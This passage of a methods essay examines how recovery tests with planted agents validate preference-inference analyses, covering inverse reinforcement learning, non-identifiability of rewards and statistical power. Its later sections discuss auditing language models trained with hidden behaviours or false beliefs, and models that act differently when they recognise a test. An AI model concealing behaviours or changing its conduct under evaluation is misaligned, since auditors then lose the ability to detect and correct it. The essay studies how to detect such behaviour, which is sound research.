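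The 4.5% for six runs per group is no better as evidence. The randomization test ranks one division of the 12 runs into two groups of six against all 924 possible divisions. At most 5% of those divisions can rank in the top 5%, so with no preference planted, the test would pass this check on any 12 numbers.

To estimate the false-positive rate properly, the researchers would need fresh runs for every comparison. A thousand comparisons of single runs would take 2,000 runs, or 1,000 to 4,800 GPU-hours at the 0.5 to 2.4 GPU-hours they report per run. The resulting estimate would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

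## Whether results on planted agents carry over to real ones

With enough computing time, a researcher can measure an error rate on planted agents as precisely as she likes, but this doesn't show whether the rate is the same for real agents.

The best argument for running the test anyway is that planted agents should be the easy case. The experimenter knows the true values behind their choices, which *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* notes is never possible with participants. The experimenter can also make the agents decide exactly as the analysis assumes, and can give the analysis an error-free description of their environment. If an analysis misjudges even these agents, there is no reason to trust it on foxes or language models, which satisfy its assumptions only roughly. Success on planted agents is much weaker evidence, because it may depend on the features that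 make them easy.

### Agents that fit the analysis too well

Many recovery tests generate agents from a model and then fit the same model to them. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* simulated 200 datasets this way and recovered two parameters of its best model with correlations of 0.948 and 0.996. These correlations show that the choices contain enough information to accurately estimate the parameters of someone who learns as the model describes, but they would be just as high if no real person learned that way.

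The remedy is to generate agents from one model and analyse them with another. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* does this through model recovery. Model recovery uses a list of candidate models, so it covers only the ways of deciding that the researchers thought of.

A wider test comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goals, expressed as a reward function, from its behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated agents in 14 by 14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. In one analysis, they assumed that every agent planned optimally. They scored this analysis by the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

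| How the agent really plans | Picks its best action | Chooses noisily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimally | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Gives in to nearby temptations it did not foresee | 96.1% | 47.7% |
| Foresees temptations and avoids them | 96.7% | 48.0% |
| Looks only a short way ahead | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| Underestimates the risk of slipping | 97.5% | 8.7% |
| Overestimates the risk of slipping | 98.9% | 92.1% |

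A recovery test that used only optimal agents would have scored 98.1%, and the researcher would have trusted an analysis that falls to 8.7% when the same agents choose noisily. The biases alone lower the score only a little, perhaps because a biased agent usually still reaches the best square, and the score depends mostly on finding that square. Noise ruins the inference for some agents and barely affects it for others, which would be hard to guess in advance, so it is worth simulating them.

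Assuming that an agent's choices are noisy can also make results worse when they aren't. With a neural network as an approximate planner, an analysis built on that assumption scored 90.7% on noisy optimal agents but 73.9% on noiseless ones.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping one's initial beliefs. In one of their grids, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond the distance it considers. An analyst who assumes the agent is far-sighted but sometimes slips concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. Chan and colleagues also found that the analyst often needs to get only the type of bias right, not its exact size, to do much better than by assuming noise.

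The analysis gives no warning when its decision model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it still returns a well-defined reward function, which may not be the agent's own. No model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

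*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, with continuous actions, it is possible to construct an agent that differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model yet leads the analysis to a badly wrong reward function. But this agent has to deviate at exactly the actions the analyst happens to observe. The paper also shows that, under a smoothness condition, the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the decision model. Roughly, this condition requires that raising the reward for an option never makes the agent turn back to an alternative it had already come to like less. Simple navigation problems can violate it.

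Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in a moon-landing game with ten human players, whose goal they knew because the game set it. The estimate of the landing site improved as their decision model came closer to how the players flew. This is encouraging, but they improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' behaviour, and a researcher who doesn't know the players' goal has no such model to move towards.

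Some wrong assumptions affect only the strength of the inferred preference. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an analysis is wrong only about the agent's precision, the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by a constant. The analysis therefore still gets the direction of each preference right.

### One behaviour, several explanations

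Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the analyst knew how the agent decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where the analyst doesn't know this.

Suppose an agent consists of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

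Suppose an agent always enters room A. At least four explanations fit.

| What the agent wants | How it decides |
| --- | --- |
| To be in A | Picks the best option |
| To be in B | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Follows the rule "enter A" |
| To perform the act of entering A | Picks the most immediately rewarding action |

Watching the agent in more buildings doesn't help distinguish the four explanations, since they can all make the same predictions in each building. Noisy choices don't help either, because in the slot-machine choice rule exp(βQ) = exp((−β)(−Q)), so an agent that favours what it values and one that favours what it dislikes can have identical choice probabilities. Confusing these two agents gets the direction of the preference wrong, whereas confusing low precision with a weak preference gets only its strength wrong.

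The consequences could be serious for anyone acting on the inferred preference. For any policy a helper adopts, some reward function fits everything the helper has observed and gives that policy a loss of at least half the largest possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation seems the obvious approach. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

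1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes one short instruction and yields the behaviour. No explanation that fits can therefore be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour.
2. Another short instruction turns that bare description into "wants nothing and follows this rule". This explanation is therefore about as short as any explanation can be. So is the one in which the agent wants to perform exactly the acts it performs.
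3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing. Wanting B and choosing perversely is therefore about as simple as wanting A and choosing well.

The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the ones in step 2, because it has to specify each of the agent's biases and how large it is, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, relying partly on evidence that people disagree about which choices are irrational. Their argument also assumes an ordinary programming language, since a language could be designed to express the right explanation in one character.

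The agent that wants nothing and follows a rule has familiar real counterparts, such as a bat that stays with its current partner or a language model that always answers "Option 1". The perverse agent may sound more far-fetched.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Shah and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. They trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and the rewards together, assuming that an agent plans the same way in all similar tasks. With no further assumption, acting on the inferred rewards earned the same 2.6% of the maximum for all 12 kinds of agent. This suggests that the network reproduced the behaviour through the planner alone and left the rewards near their starting values.

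This version also predicted the agents' moves best. For optimal agents, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new maps. A version that started from a near-optimal planner predicted only 63.6%, but its inferred rewards earned 88.5% of the maximum. As in the social dilemmas, accurate predictions are weak evidence that an analysis has found the right preference, even when the predictions are for new environments.

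Either of two additional assumptions made it possible again to infer what the agents wanted. Starting from a near-optimal planner, which amounts to assuming that agents are fairly good at getting what they want, raised the average over all 12 kinds of agent to 86.4%. Supplying the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks gave 89.5% on the rest. An analyst who knows some of the rewards can identify a perverse agent by seeing it choose badly.

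A third approach is to allow only a short list of decision procedures. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. Her route was a poor choice whichever place she preferred, but it makes sense if she failed to foresee the temptation. An analyst who allows for this kind of failure can use her route, as well as where she ended up, as evidence of her preferences.

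Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because no observation of the agent's behaviour can establish them. A recovery test can show how well an analysis works when these assumptions hold and when they fail, but not whether they hold for the real agent. Suppose an experimenter builds some agents that want A and choose well, and others that want B but choose against what they want. Their choices are identical, so an analysis that uses only choices has to give the same answer for both. If it always answers "A", its success rate depends on the mix of agents she builds. It is right every time if she builds only the first kind, and half the time if she builds equal numbers of each.

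For real agents, the known rewards have to come from another source. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward or can label it. The analyst then has to assume that the agent decides the same way on the other tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

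With a language model, researchers can inspect part of the decision procedure as well as the choices. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) put a factual record in a model's context and measured how the model ranked a true and a false answer before a random sampler picked one. The model gave false answers even when it ranked the true one higher. When the sampler's settings allowed the false answer to be picked, about one response in five was false. An analyst who saw only those responses could mistake the sampler's noise for a preference for false answers. Checking the ranking prevents that mistake, but it doesn't explain why the model ranks the answers as it does.

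### Weak, conditional and mixed preferences

Experimenters usually plant one strong, constant preference. Real preferences can be weaker, depend on the situation, or conflict with each other. The table shows how these differences affect the 40-choice test with four doors and the correct null.

| Agent | Share for A | Runs in which the test reports a preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold preference for A on every choice | 85.7% | 30.6% |
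| Twofold preference for A on a random half, none on the rest | 80.4% | 8.5% |
| Twofold preference for A on a random half, for B on the rest | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| No preference | 75% | 2.8% |

The third agent has a preference on every choice, but the test can barely distinguish it from an agent with none. With enough choices, the test would show a weak preference for B, which is also misleading. Splitting the record by situation would reveal both preferences, if the researcher knew which situations mattered.

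Recent work on language models tends to test cases where the planted behaviour is strong. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models trained to have hidden behaviours, for testing methods that try to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before testing its method. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The method worked on all seven models that passed.

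The researchers set the screening criteria in advance, and the screening was reasonable because a model that lacks the behaviour cannot test a method for finding it. But the result provides little evidence about weaker behaviours. Even for strong ones, seven successes out of seven are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-negative rate as high as 35%.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) planted effects of different sizes to test a method for finding the kinds of question a language model gets wrong more often. The simulated error rate was higher on the planted kind and 40% on other questions. The method confirmed the pattern in about 80% of simulations only when the difference reached 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the dataset, which multiplies the odds of an error by roughly five to ten. The study tested for error patterns, but a preference study with similar power would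 miss most moderate preferences.

### Side effects of planting

Training a preference into a language model can change the model in other ways, and these changes can make the preference easier or harder to find than a natural one.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained false beliefs into models and found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was an effective way to uncover them. This worked because of quirks in the training documents, which would not be present for a natural belief. *AuditBench* warns that models that readily disclose their behaviour are trivial to detect and poorly approximate concealed behaviour. A false-negative rate measured on such models would be too low.

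Other side effects make planted behaviour harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared models that showed the same planted behaviour equally often but had been trained differently. In one pair, both models showed it 71% of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words detected the behaviour less often in this damaged model. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A researcher who used only damaged models might reject a tool that works on undamaged ones.

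The 19 models are not independent cases, because they share three planted behaviours, and the tool reads internal activity instead of choices. But damage to a model could also affect its choices. According to Wang, Bau and Wallace, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that many released models of this kind had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking each planted model against its original for knowledge, conversation and naturalness, as well as for the planted behaviour.

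A real model may also act differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Suppose an analysis detects a preference in 80% of the runs where the model acts on it, but the model recognises half of all runs as tests and acts indifferent in those. The analysis then detects the preference in a little over 40% of all runs. If the model recognises every run as a test, the detection rate falls to the false-positive rate, however many choices the researcher collects.

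An experimenter could plant a preference that disappears whenever the prompt looks like a test, and measure how often the analysis misses it. But she would have to guess which cues a real model responds to.

### What a failed or passed test allows a researcher to claim

If an analysis fails the test by finding preferences in agents that have none, its findings are not evidence of preferences in real agents that may share the features that caused the error. The real agents may still have preferences, as the vampire bats showed.

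Before blaming the analysis, the researcher should check that the planting worked, since a prompt may not install the preference it describes. She should also check that the agents' behavior could have revealed their preferences. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with one of four possible reward functions. The most far-sighted drivers behaved much the same under all four, so even an analysis with the correct decision model could infer almost nothing about which one a driver had. With the most short-sighted drivers, the same analysis could in effect narrow the four down to two. A researcher who tested only far-sighted drivers might have discarded an analysis that works on more typical ones.

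A passed test supports a conditional claim. For example, a researcher might report that if an animal chooses in one of the ways she simulated and has at least a fourfold preference, her analysis would miss that preference less than 20% of the time. To make the claim apply to more real animals, she has to simulate other kinds of agents, such as ones that repeat themselves, look only a short way ahead or change their preferences with the situation. If the analysis uses only choices, she also has to assume that the animal tends to choose what it wants, because she can't check that with a recovery test.
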